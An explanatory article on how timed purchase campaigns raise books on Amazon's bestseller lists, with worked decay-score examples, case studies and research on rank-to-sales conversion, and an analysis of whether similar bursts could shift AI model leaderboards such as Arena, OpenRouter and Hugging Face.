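# Timed purchase campaigns on Amazon's bestseller lists, and whether the same tactic works on AI leaderboards

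## What are these rankings, and what does it mean to game them?

In early 2016, the book marketer Brent Underwood published a one-page book on Amazon consisting of a photograph of his foot. Within hours, it reached number one in a small category after three sales, two of them to himself. In *What Does It Take to Be A 'Best-Selling Author'?* (2016), Underwood complained that an author whose book holds the top spot for only an hour can take a screenshot and use the title "bestselling author" for life.

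Amazon's bestseller lists belong to a family of rankings that computers work out afresh, over and over, from what people have lately bought, downloaded, voted for or uploaded. Older charts moved more slowly and were harder to climb. By the mid-2000s the New York Times was polling more than 4,000 bookshops a week for its list, and clients of Underwood's firm have sold close to 10,000 copies in a week and still missed the national charts. On Amazon a burst can be far smaller. (A burst is a set of purchases, votes, downloads or submissions for one entry, which people coordinate to fall within a short time.)

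Since 2023, newer leaderboards have ranked AI models by usage, visitors' votes or test results. Researchers, AI companies and news outlets cite these leaderboards, and Arena, which runs the best-known one based on votes, has said this of its own. Whether a burst of activity can raise a model's rank, as a burst of purchases raises a book's on Amazon, probably depends more on how each leaderboard calculates its rankings than on how many people take part.

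Three things about a ranking matter for gaming it: the activity it counts, its update rule, and the moment at which people look. Amazon counts orders, while an AI chart may count votes or the amount of text a model has handled. The update rule is the formula by which new activity changes an entry's score. The moment matters because somebody who reads "number one bestseller" in an author's biography can't look up the list as it stood at the time. All that remains is a snapshot, the state of the ranking at one moment, which people keep as a screenshot or even use to settle a bet. Underwood told NextShark, for *Man Reveals How Scam Artists Hack Amazon to Become ‘Best Selling’ Authors*, that authors use bestseller status to pass as experts and get better speaking work.

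### Three update rules

Suppose an entry receives 100 units of activity on Monday and nothing for the rest of the week. Its score on Friday depends entirely on the rule the ranking uses to update scores.

Amazon uses a decaying score, in which each sale counts for less as it ages. According to Amazon's *Sales Ranking*, a help page for authors, recent activity weighs more than older activity, but a book's whole history still plays some part. The speed of decay can be expressed as a half-life, the time after which a sale counts for half as much. With a half-life of one day, chosen here only to keep the arithmetic simple, 100 units sold on Monday count as 50 on Tuesday, 25 on Wednesday and about 6 on Friday. A book that those sales lifted to first place on Monday would be roughly back at its earlier rank by Friday.

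Under this rule, the peak score depends on when the sales happen as well as how many there are. If the same 100 units had sold at 20 a day from Monday to Friday, the score would have risen all week and peaked at about 39. Selling them all on one day gives a peak two and a half times as high.

Some sites use a cruder version, a trailing window. Activity counts in full for a fixed number of days and then stops counting, so the score drops suddenly rather than gradually. With a seven-day window, the entry still has its 100 units on Friday but none by the middle of the following week.

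The keeper of a chart with a pooled score, by contrast, fits the score to all the votes collected so far, so it depends on which way the votes went and not on when they were cast. If a model has 9,900 earlier votes, half of them wins, and its supporters add 100 wins on Monday, its share of wins goes from 50% to 50.5%. On Friday it is still 50.5%, and it would be the same if the 100 votes had arrived over a month. (Real voting boards fit something more elaborate than a share of wins, so a model's score can also drift a little when its opponents collect votes.) The effect of the burst is small, but it does not fade. The exception is a model with no history, whose score depends entirely on Monday's 100 votes until others vote. Requiring a minimum number of votes before a model appears on the chart prevents much of this problem.

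Under a best-score rule, the site counts only an entrant's highest result. If the 100 units are 100 uploaded files, the score on Monday evening is that of the best file, and it is the same on Friday. The other 99 files only gave the entrant more chances at a high result. The entrant's rank can fall during the week if somebody else does better, but the score can only go up.

So concentrating activity in time, which is the whole point of a timed campaign, pays off directly only where old activity fades.

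### The AI leaderboards, and when they change

Most AI leaderboards do not update immediately after a vote or submission.

Hugging Face is a site where developers publish AI models for others to download. In June 2026, its *Models* page listed 2,977,069 of them in order of "Trending", a popularity ranking. The name suggests a score that decays over time or covers only a short period, but the company appears not to have published the formula or how often it recomputes the list. When a user asked about the criteria in the forum thread *What Factors Determine the "Trending" Sort on Hugging Face Models?*, another user replied that the answer was "probably not publicized". The download count beside each model covers the last 30 days, as someone explained in another thread, *Model download statistics*, to a researcher who had seen the supposed total for one of OpenAI's models fall overnight.

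OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests on to models from many companies, is much more explicit. It ranks models by tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It adds up the tokens for each day in Universal Time and shows totals for the last one, seven and thirty complete days, so a developer's usage can't affect these totals until the day is over. The figures in OpenRouter's data feed also end by default with the last completed day, according to its documentation, *Daily token totals for top 50 models*.

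In the toy case, Monday's 100 units would first show up on Tuesday, in all three totals. They would stay in the one-day total for a day, the seven-day total for a week, and the thirty-day total for a month. The choice of window also affects the rankings of real models. In November 2026, Hy4, a new model from the Chinese company Tencent, ranked second on the one-day list and third on the seven-day list. It was missing from the thirty-day top ten, where its preview version, which OpenRouter counts separately, ranked sixth.

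Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one. Each comparison is called a battle. Arena (2026) ranked 427 models on its text board of 22 November, using 9,241,799 votes. LLaMA 13B, a model from early 2023, was in 426th place. It has presumably not been in a battle for years but still has a rating, as one would expect if the score pools old votes with new ones.

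Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, describes ranking models by a regression over the votes. Its record of changes refers to a Bradley–Terry fit, which gives each model a number such that the difference between two models' numbers predicts which will win a battle. Arena also publishes its boards as dated versions. According to LMArena's *FAQ*, which was still online in January 2026, each vote instead updates the two models' scores by Elo, the rating system used in chess, which would mean that scores change with every vote. The FAQ looks like an older or simplified account, and the policy is the better guide.

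Arena does not seem to promise any schedule for new versions. Its help page from March 2026 says only that rankings update as Arena collects more comparisons. In practice, new versions appear days apart. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records additions to the text board on 2, 8, 13, 20 and 22 October 2026, and Arena may have recalculated the rankings in between without listing it there. The pace was similar in December 2024, when the file history of LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* shows new versions every few days and never more than two weeks apart. Arena also does not list a new model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more.

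Arena's pool doesn't always include all votes so far, because Arena can remove votes afterwards. In July 2026, it limited the scores of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four boards to votes from 1 July onwards. Someone has to decide to remove a burst from a pooled board, whereas a decaying score loses it automatically.

The remaining boards score a submitted model or file, and for these "updates on submission" is at least partly true. Kaggle runs contests in which entrants upload predictions, or the code that produces them, and the site marks them against hidden answers. It scores the public part of the test immediately, according to Packt's *The Kaggle Book*. The ranking shown during the contest is provisional. Kaggle limits the number of submissions per day, and at the end two submissions per entrant go forward, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. These are the two best on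 the public part unless the entrant picks others, and their results on a reserved part of the data decide the final order. DrivenData, a similar contest site, uses "Your best submission so far", according to the forum thread *Which submission is picked for the leaderboard*: the best public score determines the public place, and the best private score determines the private place.

Benchmark boards are similar to these contests. A benchmark is a fixed test for AI models, and Hugging Face hosts boards that rank models by their results on such tests, according to its *Accessing Benchmark Leaderboard Data*. How often the boards change is unclear, but each presumably stays the same until someone adds a result.

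Amazon tells sellers that it updates its bestseller lists every hour, and that an order can take up to 12 hours to show. But it tells authors that it updates the lists at least once a day.

### Coordinated, paid and fake activity

People call several different things "gaming", and some of them are much worse than others.

The first case is a group of real buyers who agree on a date. *Amazon Sales Rank*, from the small publisher MSI Press, openly advises authors to concentrate their sales in a short time if they can, for instance by selling at a workshop, on the grounds that 300 copies in one hour register as more activity than 300 copies over a month. It is hard to see what is wrong with this, since everybody at the workshop wanted the book and paid for it. Publishers also bunch sales whenever they announce a publication date, and a company that asks its users to try a new AI model on launch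 day is doing much the same. Amazon excludes activity that may not reflect customer demand, such as cancelled orders, but the workshop sales did reflect demand.

Yet someone who reads the chart that evening will probably come away with a false belief, even though each purchase was honest. Most people would take "number one" to mean that the book generally sells better than the others on the list, when it may have outsold them only for an afternoon. The chart doesn't show how briefly the book led.

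A book can produce this effect without a coordinated campaign. The novelist April Henry reports that *The Lonely Dead* was an Amazon bestseller in various subcategories several times without any manipulation, and adds that an ebook needs few sales to lead a limited category. Underwood said in an interview for *Here's How People Fake Being Best-Selling Authors* that he later thought a single copy might have been enough. If misleading the reader were enough to count as gaming, Henry's book would count as well as Underwood's, which can't be right. Much of the problem comes from small categories and what people read into the word "bestseller", and that part would remain even if every timed campaign stopped.

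It is easier to object to purchases or votes that people were paid or told to make. A sale is normally some evidence that the buyer wanted the thing enough to pay for it, but these sales are not. Underwood's foot book is a mild example. He bought two copies himself and asked friends to buy it, and presumably none of them was eager to read it. Still, the money was real, and in Amazon's records three such orders may look the same as three orders placed at a workshop. Some cases are also hard to classify, such as a cousin who buys a copy out of loyalty and never opens it. On Arena, only votes cast while the models' names are hidden count, so a paid voter must first work out which answer came from the model they want to favour.

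Automated or fake activity has no interested person behind it: orders that the buyer means to cancel, accounts that belong to nobody, a script that repeatedly requests the same file. For books this is plainly fraud, but a good deal of honest activity around AI models is automated. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that every request for certain files counts as a download, and that the site collects no information from users to count them. A company's test server that downloads a model again for each run therefore adds to the total just as a script written to inflate it would. OpenRouter's rankings also count traffic through a programming interface, where software normally sends the requests. Since most of the activity on charts of AI use is automated, the people who run them have to judge what the traffic was for.

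## How does Amazon turn purchases into a rank?

Amazon's Best Sellers Rank shows how well an item sells relative to others, with 1 being the best. Amazon does not publish the formula. Outsiders have learned about it from Amazon's help pages and from authors and researchers who have bought books and watched how the rank changed.

According to all the help pages, a book's sales history counts toward its rank, and recent sales count most. Amazon also tells authors that rank is relative, so a book with flat sales can climb when other books' sales slow. One sale may barely affect a very popular book's rank but may lift a slow seller a long way. Books with long, steady sales records tend to move less than new ones, presumably because their older sales still count toward their rank.

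It is unclear how far back the sales history behind a rank goes, because Amazon's guide for sellers refers to all-time sales in one place and to the past two years in another. The difference hardly matters for a timed campaign if a sale loses most of its weight within days.

### What counts, and how soon it shows

Glenn_Amazon wrote in *Listings Lounge*, a staff post on Amazon's forum for sellers, that sales are the only factor. Amazon's answers to sellers say that an ebook's sales rank is also affected by borrows through Kindle Unlimited, a subscription that lets readers borrow ebooks instead of buying them. Amazon looks at different aspects of the borrow when it pays the author. The two statements probably don't conflict, because Glenn_Amazon was writing for people who sell things like pillows, which aren't borrowed.

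Amazon does not count page views or customer reviews toward a book's rank, although people often claim that page views count. People who visit a book's page without buying the book therefore do not raise its rank.

According to Amazon's *Timelines*, a help page for authors, an ebook bought as a gift counts towards the rank only if the recipient redeems it within 24 hours. Copies that an author gives away in a free promotion don't count towards the paid lists. Rosenthal (2016), an author and publisher who tracked the ranks for years, writes in *Amazon Sales Ranking and Author Rank*, an unofficial analysis, that used copies from other sellers on the site also count. If so, a book can rank higher than its author would expect from their own sales reports.

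On timing, Amazon's pages seem to contradict each other:

| Page | How often ranks update | Delay before a sale shows |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's answers to sellers | Every hour | Up to 12 hours |
| Amazon's guide for sellers | Several times a day | Not given |
| Amazon's *Sales Ranking*, for authors | At least once a day | Up to 2 days |
| Amazon's *Timelines*, for authors | Hourly | 24 to 48 hours after the first completed sale |
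| Amazon's help page for customers | "Frequently" | Not given |

These pages are undated, but part of the answers to sellers must date from 2016 or earlier, because in it Amazon promises to fix a fault with free ebooks by the end of 2016.

All five could be true at once. A list that changes every hour also changes at least once a day, and the delay is the time an order takes to enter the calculation, which is separate from how often the list changes. The longest delay, given in *Timelines*, seems to apply to a book's first sale, before which the book has no rank.

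Outside observations fit this reading. *Mathematical analysis of long tail economy using stochastic ranking processes* (Hattori and Hattori, 2008) reports that ranks on Amazon's Japanese site changed every hour. When a customer ordered a copy of a slow-selling book, its rank jumped at the update one to two hours later. The novelist Dan Koboldt estimated a longer lag of around eight hours after he arranged for about 57 people to buy his book *The Rogue Retrieval* on the same day, according to *I've become unreasonably attached with the only metric for my success*, a post on the publishing journalist Jane Friedman's site.

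So "hourly" can safely be read to mean only that the list's order may change every hour. A purchase made at noon may not appear by one o'clock, and purchases made together may be split across updates, which presumably matters to somebody planning a burst.

Amazon used to be more specific about how it ranked books. *The Dynamics of Book Sales*, by Deschâtres and Sornette, reproduces its old statement that it updated the top 10,000 ranks every hour to reflect the previous 24 hours' sales, the next 100,000 daily and the rest monthly. One book fell to about 100,000th place as its sales dried up, then jumped into the top few thousand, apparently because Amazon had switched to ranking it by its long-run sales. Amazon replaced this system in late 2004, so measurements from before then may not hold for the present one. A blog post from that December, *New Amazon.com ranking system*, describes authors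 who had no idea what the new numbers meant.

### A worked example

The simplest formula that behaves roughly as Amazon describes is this:

new score = *a* × old score + sales this hour

Here *a* is a number slightly below 1. Every hour the old score shrinks a little, and new sales are added at full weight. Amazon doesn't publish its formula, and the real calculation is surely more complicated, but this version is enough to show how long a burst of sales can keep a book ahead of a steady seller.

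Suppose the half-life is 24 hours. Then *a*²⁴ = 1/2, so *a* is about 0.9715. If a rival book sells two copies an hour, its score will level off when its hourly loss equals its hourly gain, at 2 ÷ (1 − 0.9715), or about 70.

If an unknown book with a score of zero sells 100 copies in one hour, its score rises to 100 and it takes first place. Its score falls to just under 71 after 12 hours and below 69 after 13. The book therefore outranks the rival for about 12 hours, even though the rival sells 336 copies that week, more than three times as many.

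Spreading the 100 copies out costs the book most or all of that lead:

| How the 100 copies sell | Peak score | Time ahead of the rival |
|---|---|---|
| All in one hour | 100 | About 12 hours |
| Evenly over 24 hours | 73 | About 3 hours |
| Evenly over a week | 21 | None |

Whether the burst takes the lead depends on the half-life, which is an assumption. The burst has to exceed about 35 hours of the rival's sales, or roughly one and a half half-lives' worth. If the half-life were a week, the rival's score would be about 486, and 100 copies would be far too few. If it were six hours, the rival's score would be only 18, and the burst would lead for nearly 15 hours. The week-long campaign fails whatever the half-life, because under this rule a book that sells steadily but more slowly than its rival can never overtake it.

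Koboldt's experiment gives a rough idea of the half-life. His 57 or so buyers moved the book from around 145,000th place to 4,748th in the Kindle Store, and the effect wore off in about four days. After four days, 57 purchases would count as fewer than 4 if the half-life were 24 hours, but as about 38 if it were a week, which should have kept the book fairly close to its peak. A half-life of about a day, or perhaps somewhat less, therefore seems more plausible than a week. This estimate relies on one book and one author's judgement of when the effect had worn off.

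A formula with a single half-life is also incomplete if Amazon really considers a book's entire history, because it gives almost no weight to a sale from last year. Adding a second score that fades much more slowly would come closer to Amazon's description. A burst of sales would still produce a sharp peak, but a book that had sold well for years would rank above a new book with the same recent sales.

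### How many sales a rank stands for

Amazon shows the rank and keeps the sales to itself, which has annoyed economists as much as authors. Chevalier and Goolsbee (2003), in *Measuring Prices and Price Competition Online*, wanted to know how buyers at Amazon and Barnes & Noble responded to prices. They had ranks for about 20,000 books but no sales figures, so they assumed a power law:

sales = *C* × rank^(−β)

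*C* is a constant, and the exponent β measures how steeply sales fall as one goes down the list. If β is 1, a book at rank 500 sells twice as many copies as a book at rank 1,000. *The internet book race*, an article about their work, gives a similar rule of thumb that sales roughly double each time the rank number halves.

To estimate β, Chevalier and Goolsbee bought enough copies of one book to raise its weekly Amazon sales from 14 to 20, then watched its rank change. This gave an estimate of 0.855, according to *The Challenges of Using Ranks to Estimate Sales* (2023). A newspaper list of offline bestsellers that included sales figures gave an estimate of 0.671. Buying copies is cheap, but the method works only for books that sell slowly enough for a handful of extra copies to change their rank.

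*A Longer Tail?* (Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith, 2009) uses actual sales data. Its sample from 2000 covered ranks from 238 to 961,367 and gave a β of 0.871, and the fitted line accounted for 80% of the variation in logged weekly sales. A second sample covered 1,598 titles from one large publisher over ten weeks in the summer of 2008. In a subsample that matched the ranks of the earlier sample, β was 0.613 and the line accounted for only 31% of the variation. A book's rank was therefore a much less accurate guide to its weekly sales in 2008 than in 2000.

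The formula from 2000 did well in at least one informal check. *Web Page Hits, Amazon.com's Sales Rank, and Actual Sales*, on spinellis.gr, describes using it to estimate weekly sales of the writer's own programming book, *Code Reading*, from hourly ranks. Once adjusted for Amazon's market share, the estimates matched the publisher's royalty statements.

The table below gives the copies per week that the two fitted lines imply. The last column converts Rosenthal's estimates from copies per day to copies per week. Those estimates date from 2004 or earlier and are taken from Deschâtres and Sornette.

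| Overall rank | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2000 data | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2008 data | Rosenthal's estimates, in Deschâtres and Sornette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 675 | 186 | 210 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 45 | 70 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 11 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1 |

The estimates are close at rank 10,000 but far apart at rank 100, which lies outside the data behind both lines. None of them is a reliable guide to sales today. *The internet book race* already called the 2001 conversion obsolete because online sales had grown so much since then. The general pattern is probably still useful, though. Moving from 100,000th place to 10,000th took roughly ten extra copies a week, and moving from there to 1,000th took several times as many.

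A deeper problem is that book sales don't follow a power law. *The Challenges of Using Ranks to Estimate Sales* used nearly complete data on US sales of printed fiction and children's books from 2004 to 2016, collected from about 16,000 shops and websites. Under a power law, β would be the same all the way down the list, but it was about 0.5 among the biggest sellers and 3.9 among editions that sold one or two copies a year. A straight line through the logged data for 2009 implied total sales of 366 trillion copies, while a simple curve implied 374 million. The true figure was 424 million.

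(The ranks in that study come from the sales data and not from Amazon, so Amazon's weighting of recent sales plays no part in the result.)

Brynjolfsson and colleagues had noticed the same bend in their data from 2008. When they let β vary, it rose from about 0.8 for ranks better than about 130,000 to about 1.7 for ranks worse than about 450,000. With a single β, they would have estimated that books beyond 100,000th place accounted for 83% of Amazon's book sales. Letting β vary lowered that estimate to 37%.

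The early estimates of β all lie between 0.67 and 1.11, but they came mostly from fairly successful books. They are least reliable for the slow sellers that people usually try to push up a list.

The same data show why one sale matters so much to an obscure book. In an average year, about 136,000 of these editions sold only one or two copies, so an edition that sold a third copy moved ahead of all of them. At the top, a β of 0.5 means that doubling a book's sales would move it from 40th place to 10th, but that would take thousands of extra copies.

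### The drift between sales

A power law relates a book's rank to its rate of sales, but it doesn't describe how the rank changes in the days after a sale. Hattori and Hattori modeled those changes with the stochastic ranking process. Its only rule is that when a copy of a book sells, the book moves to the front of the queue and every book that was ahead of it moves back one place. Each book sells at random moments, at its own average rate.

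After a book sells, it drops one place each time a lower-ranked book sells. Its rank is therefore one more than the number of other titles that have sold since its last sale. If a title sells at an average rate *w*, the chance that it goes unsold for a time *t* is e^(−*wt*). So the share of the catalogue that has moved ahead of the book after time *t* is 1 minus the average of e^(−*wt*) over all titles.

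With hundreds of thousands of titles, the chance in individual books' sales averages out, and a book's path down the list becomes almost perfectly smooth. Every book follows the same path in this model, so popular books drift back as fast as the others but jump to the front again sooner.

The rule works even though Amazon counts more than the last sale, and *Stochastic ranking process with time dependent intensities* (2010) gives a good reason why. Most books in an online shop's catalogue sell less than one copy a month, so the sale before last is too old to matter, and any sensible ranking by recent popularity will put them in order of their latest sale. The decaying score produces the same order, because if only one sale still counts for each book, the book with the newest sale has the highest score.

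When a slow seller sold a copy on the Japanese site, it jumped to somewhere around 10,000th rather than first, because books that sold at least one copy an hour held the places above that. A single purchase can therefore move a book past hundreds of thousands of others and still leave it far from the top of the overall list.

Hattori and Hattori fitted the model to the rank of one book on Amazon.co.jp, which they recorded 77 times between two sales, from the end of May to mid-August 2007. The book fell about 200,000 places in the first five days, then fell more and more slowly. The fitted curve was typically off by about 14,000 places, or 2% of the roughly 860,000 titles counted as active in the fit. That is good for such a simple rule, although random sales alone should have produced an error nearer 0.1%. Part of the extra error may come from a small jump in rank after about 300 hours, perhaps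 because Amazon had removed out-of-print titles from its catalogue.

When the Hattoris added 27 weekly readings from the following winter, the same shape of curve fit with hardly any change in the size of the error. But their estimate of how steeply sales fall with rank, expressed as β, went from about 1.6 to about 1.3. Both values are above the early American estimates, as one would expect from a method that includes so many slow sellers.

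Hattori and Hattori (2008), in *Equation of motion for incompressible mixed fluid driven by evaporation*, also tested the model on 2ch.net, a Japanese bulletin board that does follow the rule. It moves a discussion to the top of its index whenever someone posts in it. They followed 12 discussions on a board of 795 through one afternoon and evening. All 12 moved down the index along the same curve, which was typically off by about two places.

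In the model, buying ten copies at once is no better than buying one, because a single purchase already moves the book to the front. With a decaying score, extra copies help, but with diminishing returns. Two copies bought today count as much as one bought a half-life later, so doubling the size of a burst delays the book's drift down the list by only one half-life. Buying 64 copies instead of one delays it by six half-lives.

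A burst lasts longer if it sets off further sales. Deschâtres and Sornette searched the rank histories of about 14,000 books, up to April 2004, for sudden or gradual peaks in the top 50. In June 2002, *Strong Women Stay Young* rose from a rank in the 2,000s to sixth place in less than 12 hours after an article in the New York Times. Sales on the tenth day were about a fifth of their first-day level after sudden peaks like this one, and about two fifths after peaks that had built up slowly, apparently by word of mouth. These figures are rough, because the researchers had to infer sales from ranks, and the clearest comparison rests on 30 peaks. But both declines are much slower than that of a score with a half-life of a day. Presumably readers of the article told other people about the book, which friends who buy a copy as a favour may not do.

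### Small categories

So far we have discussed a book's overall rank, but most claims to be "number one" refer to a category. A book only has to outsell the others in its category to rank first there, however badly they sell, so the size of the category matters a great deal.

If a shop has a million titles and each category is a random sample of them, the best seller in a category of 10,000 books will typically rank around 100th overall. That rank meant about 200 copies a week on two of the three estimates in the table. In a category of 100 books, the smallest in which Amazon awards a bestseller badge, the best seller will typically rank around 10,000th and sell about 12 copies a week. Under the formula with a 24-hour half-life, 12 copies a week gives a score of about 2.5. Three sales, the number that took Underwood's foot book to number one, would beat that score if they came within an hour,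 and would keep a book ahead for about six hours.

Some categories contain more popular books than a random sample would. Koboldt's sales of about 57 copies earned him 24th place in Time Travel but only 50th in Technothrillers.

A title's paperback and ebook each have their own overall rank. Amazon combines the activity of both formats in its category lists for books, but counts only the ebook in the Kindle Store's category lists. A campaign whose buyers choose different formats may therefore do better in a book category than either overall rank would suggest.

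A product's rank can differ widely from one list to the next. Glenn_Amazon gives the example of a product ranked 32nd in Home & Kitchen and first in Pillows. For books, Amazon shows ranks in at most three categories, and customers' activity influences which three. Amazon tells customers that it picks popular subcategories in which an item ranks highly, to show where the item "really stands out". This helps shoppers, but it also means that a product page tends to show an item's most flattering ranks.

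## What does a timed purchase campaign cost, and what does it bring?

In a timed campaign on Amazon, the author usually files the book in a small category, cuts its price, asks supporters to buy on the same date and often at the same hour, and takes a screenshot when the book reaches the top. The choice of category matters most. Boing Boing's summary of Underwood's foot book, *Amazon Bestseller status is meaningless* (2016), told readers to "avoid the busy categories".

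A low price reduces what supporters have to spend and also attracts strangers. Late in 2012, Amazon cut the prices of 12 well-known books to $4.99 or less, each for one day. According to Publishers Weekly's *Bargain Prices and Amazon Promo Equal Big Sales* (2012), all 12 rose in Amazon's rankings that day, and many reached number one overall. *Weeknights with Giada*, a cookbook, went from 554th to 11th at $3.99, and its weekly sales rose from about 2,000 copies to nearly 7,000. Amazon also promoted the offers, so these gains can't be attributed to the price alone.

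The shared date matters because Amazon's score seems to fade within days, so copies that sell a week apart hardly add up.

### Campaigns for a few dollars

Underwood followed these steps with his foot book at almost no cost. He called the photograph *Putting My Foot Down*, made a cover with Amazon's tool, and filed the book under transpersonal psychology and under Freemasonry and secret societies. Amazon approved it within hours.

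Underwood says the whole project took about five minutes and cost less than $3, which suggests he charged 99 cents for the book, the lowest price Amazon allowed. Three sales took it to number one in the psychology category, where it received Amazon's orange banner for the top seller. It also reached number two in the Freemasonry category.

After the press picked up the story, Amazon removed the book. Underwood told NextShark that Amazon did so because it was not a real book. The publisher Thought Catalog then offered him a deal and brought out a "revised and expanded" edition with 30 more photographs of his foot. He promised the royalties to a children's writing charity. The stunt led to a book contract because of the articles about it, since three sales in transpersonal psychology were unlikely to interest a publisher.

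The Hustle, an online business publication, had tried something similar in July 2015, some months before Underwood. For *Part 2* (2015) of a series on Kindle publishing, its writer set out to produce a number one romance novel in a week without writing one. He took a text that he believed to be out of copyright, changed the characters' names and invented an author, Amber Ward of Ohio. Amazon noticed that the text was available elsewhere on the web and asked about it, but put the book on sale after he resubmitted it. (The novel was in fact Anna Cleary's and had been in copyright since 2008. The Hustle apologised to Cleary.)

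The book rose to sixth place in African-American Romance within two days and then stopped rising. Amazon moved it to two less competitive categories at the writer's request, and it soon ranked first in both. People downloaded it 1,815 times during the promotion, and about 50 of those people were friends of the writer.

But those downloads were free, and the book led only the free lists, which Amazon keeps apart from the paid ones. It sold nine copies and earned $9.96, while the cover picture cost $20 and the fake reviews $2.50. The book was free for most of its short life, so it had little chance to sell. The writer thought the method could bring in a comfortable salary after some months, but the test doesn't show whether that's true. It also doesn't show how much the rank helped and how much the reviews did, because friends and paid reviewers had given the book 45 reviews, averaging 4.8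 stars, before most strangers saw it.

A more honest campaign still worked in 2026. In *How My Book Experiment Hit #1 on Amazon (For a Few Days)*, the blogger canro91 (2026) describes turning a popular self-help post into a short book and paying a promotion site to mention it. The book sold 19 copies on the day of the mention and 9 the next, and climbed from 165th place to first in Personal Transformation & Spirituality. It lost the top place after two days, and by the end of the week it was 44th in another category. This drop is roughly what we would expect from a score with a half-life of about a day. Supporters did not have to coordinate their purchases, because the site's mailing prompted people to buy at about the same time.

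### Campaigns with many readers

In 2010, three editors took first place among all books on Amazon with *Machine of Death*, an anthology of stories about a machine that tells people how they will die. They had spent years looking for a publisher. David Malki ! wrote in *MOD-Day is OCTOBER 26* (2010) that six agents had loved the book but that nobody would buy an anthology without a famous name in it.

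Malki and Ryan North, two of the book's editors, drew web comics with large followings. They asked their readers to buy the book on Amazon on 26 October to make it the number one bestseller for one day. Malki believed a few hundred sales would be enough.

*Machine of Death* sold over 5,000 copies on the day of its campaign. According to a flyer for the book, it reached first place on Amazon at around 10 a.m. Pacific time and stayed there for more than 24 hours, though the editors had spent nothing on marketing. It beat a new book by the broadcaster Glenn Beck, who complained about it on the radio the next day.

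It is hard to say whether a few hundred copies would have been enough. Brynjolfsson and colleagues fitted two lines to Amazon's sales. Extended to rank one, the line from 2000 implies about 5,300 copies a day and the line from 2008 about 450. Neither fit included books near the top, so the editors had no good way to know in advance how many copies they needed, and they were right to aim high.

The book also kept selling. A reader found it in 13th place four days later, which could have been mostly the effect of the burst. But on 24 November, Creative Commons (2010), the licensing organisation, announced that it was Amazon's number one science fiction anthology. A sale's weight in the ranking halves about every day, so the October copies would have counted for practically nothing by then, and new people must have been buying the book.

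Besides sales, the campaign brought interest from agents, publishers and distributors, who were writing to the editors within three days, Malki (2010) reports in *Did somebody say STREET TEAM*. An agent who had failed to sell the book tried again, and some big publishers asked for the rights. The editors turned the publishers down and arranged their own distribution, and US bookshops could soon order the book through a national distributor, according to the *Machine of Death* website. A large publisher brought out a sequel in 2013.

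The rank doesn't explain all of this, because the editors already had a large audience and Beck's complaint gave newspapers a story. But agents had tried to sell the book before and found no buyer, and big publishers asked for the rights within days of its reaching number one. In this case at least, a day at number one seems to have persuaded publishers that the book would sell, which they had doubted before.

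In a comment under Malki's post, the novelist Ben Tripp reported a smaller campaign for the zombie novel *Rise Again*, which had climbed from around three-millionth place to between 3,000th and 4,000th. Tripp thought the campaign lacked a common goal, such as pushing the book up the charts, that would make people join in. Tripp had only asked them to buy a good book.

An author without a following has to pay for advertising, and usually also gives up most of the book's price. The Creative Penn (2016), a site for independent authors, describes a week when its author cut the price of a set of thrillers from $6.99 to 99 cents and paid for several advertisements at once, hoping to make a bestseller list. The set sold 6,231 copies through four shops, 4,294 of them on Amazon, and reached number one in Terrorism Thrillers.

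Those sales brought in $2,524, or about 41 cents a copy, before the cost of advertising. At full price, about 880 copies would have earned as much if the shops had kept the same share. The author also counted extra sales of other books that week, and argued that a campaign like this brings visibility and readers even if it misses the list. That is a sensible reason for a novelist with a long backlist to sell one title cheaply, but it is much less help to a writer with only one book.

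### What the paid services sell

A campaign can benefit its author in two ways. Strangers may see the book on the list and buy it, but this is worth much only if people look at the list and buyers like the book enough to finish it and tell others. The author may also profit from the title of "bestselling author", which requires only a snapshot of the list and doesn't depend on whether anybody reads the book.

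Companies that sell bestseller campaigns have mostly been selling the bestseller title rather than book sales. Underwood listed several of their offers in 2016. Heart Centered Media promised "Guaranteed Bestseller Status" for three payments of $1,333, while warning that "Book Sales are NOT Guaranteed". Other sellers charged $3,250, $2,497 and $997 for services or courses with the same aim. Even the cheapest of these cost over 300 times what Underwood had spent to get the title himself, though prices have presumably changed since then.

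Underwood has a commercial interest here because his company sells book marketing, though he says it never guarantees bestseller status. But the warning about sales came from the company selling the campaign, and it makes sense. A seller can guarantee first place in a quiet category, where a few purchases are enough, but not that strangers will want the book.

The best evidence of what bestseller status is worth concerns the New York Times list, not Amazon's. In an interview for *Here's How People Fake Being Best-Selling Authors*, Underwood said that speakers' agencies pay more for a New York Times bestselling author, so for someone who gives many talks the decision "comes down to a math equation". Getting onto that list can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and one week on it is enough to claim to be a bestselling author for life. A speaker who charges a few thousand dollars more per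 talk could earn that back over some years.

Almost all the evidence about what an Amazon bestseller title brings comes from the claims of people in the trade. Underwood told NextShark that the title brings speaking work and more money from clients. He also said that one of the sellers he had criticised boasted of taking in more than $1 million from a publishing course in a year, and of giving a Lexus and a smart car to the people who brought in the most customers. If that is true, many authors believe a bestseller title is worth paying for. Nobody seems to have measured what it adds to a fee or to a client's trust, so it is unclear whether they are right. The title probably works best on people who don't know how little it takes to get one, and there may be fewer of them since 2016.

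### Does a place on a chart bring more buyers?

The other payoff, the extra sales that come from being on a chart, is easier to study. But items reach the top of a chart because they already sell well, so their high sales don't show how much the chart itself adds. To measure that, a researcher needs items that were on or off the chart for reasons unrelated to demand.

The New York Times built its bestseller list from a sample of shops, so it sometimes left off a book that had sold enough copies. In *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety* (a 2006 manuscript, published as a journal article in 2007), Sorensen compared the list with nearly complete sales records for more than 1,200 hardcover novels from 2001 and 2002, and found 182 omissions involving 109 books, most of them narrow misses.

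He then compared 44 books that first appeared in the bottom three of the list's 15 places with 75 that should have appeared there but didn't. In the week of publication, sales of the listed books fell by 7.6% and sales of the omitted ones by 22.7%, so a place on the list meant about 19% more sales that week. With so few books, the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

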